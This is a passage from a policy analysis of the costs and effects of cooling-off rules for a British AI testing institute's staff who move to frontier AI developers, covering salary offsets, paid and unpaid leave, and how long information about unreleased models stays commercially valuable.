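The totals are about 1.5% and 3.3% of the British institute's £66 million budget, so it could afford either rule. The number of lost applicants is a guess, and the value of their work could be much higher. Losing the only virologist might stop all biological testing for a year.

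The institute could instead raise salaries to make up for the rule. A new tester with a 40% chance of joining a developer after four years would expect to lose £71,000 under the six-month rule, or £17,750 for each year she worked at the institute. Paying all 100 testers that much more would cost about £1.8 million a year, on top of the £725,000 for leavers. Accepting two empty posts would be cheaper, unless nobody else could cover those specialties.

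Even under the longer rule, most of the financial incentive to move remains. If the tester expects to spend four years at the developer, the job is worth £1.42 million more to her than staying. A six-month delay removes an eighth of that gain, and a twelve-month delay removes a quarter. This is consistent with Kalmenovitz and colleagues' prediction that a longer limit would have a small effect.

Cooling-off periods do more to protect information. A tester's knowledge of an unreleased model loses much of its commercial value once the model is on sale and competitors can study it. Six months would often be long enough for that to happen, so doubling the period might add more burden than protection.

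An unpaid period would save the institute £72,500 per leaver over six months, but it would raise each leaver's loss to £250,000 and probably deter more applicants. It would also be hardest on people without savings. The institute could stop paying anyone who took another job during the period, such as a university post.

The period could also start on the day she last tested a frontier model. If she spent her last three months at the institute on other work, she would need only three months of paid leave, at a cost of £36,250. The rule would also have to stop the developer from making up her lost pay with a signing bonus, because the bonus would restore the temptation that the delay had reduced.
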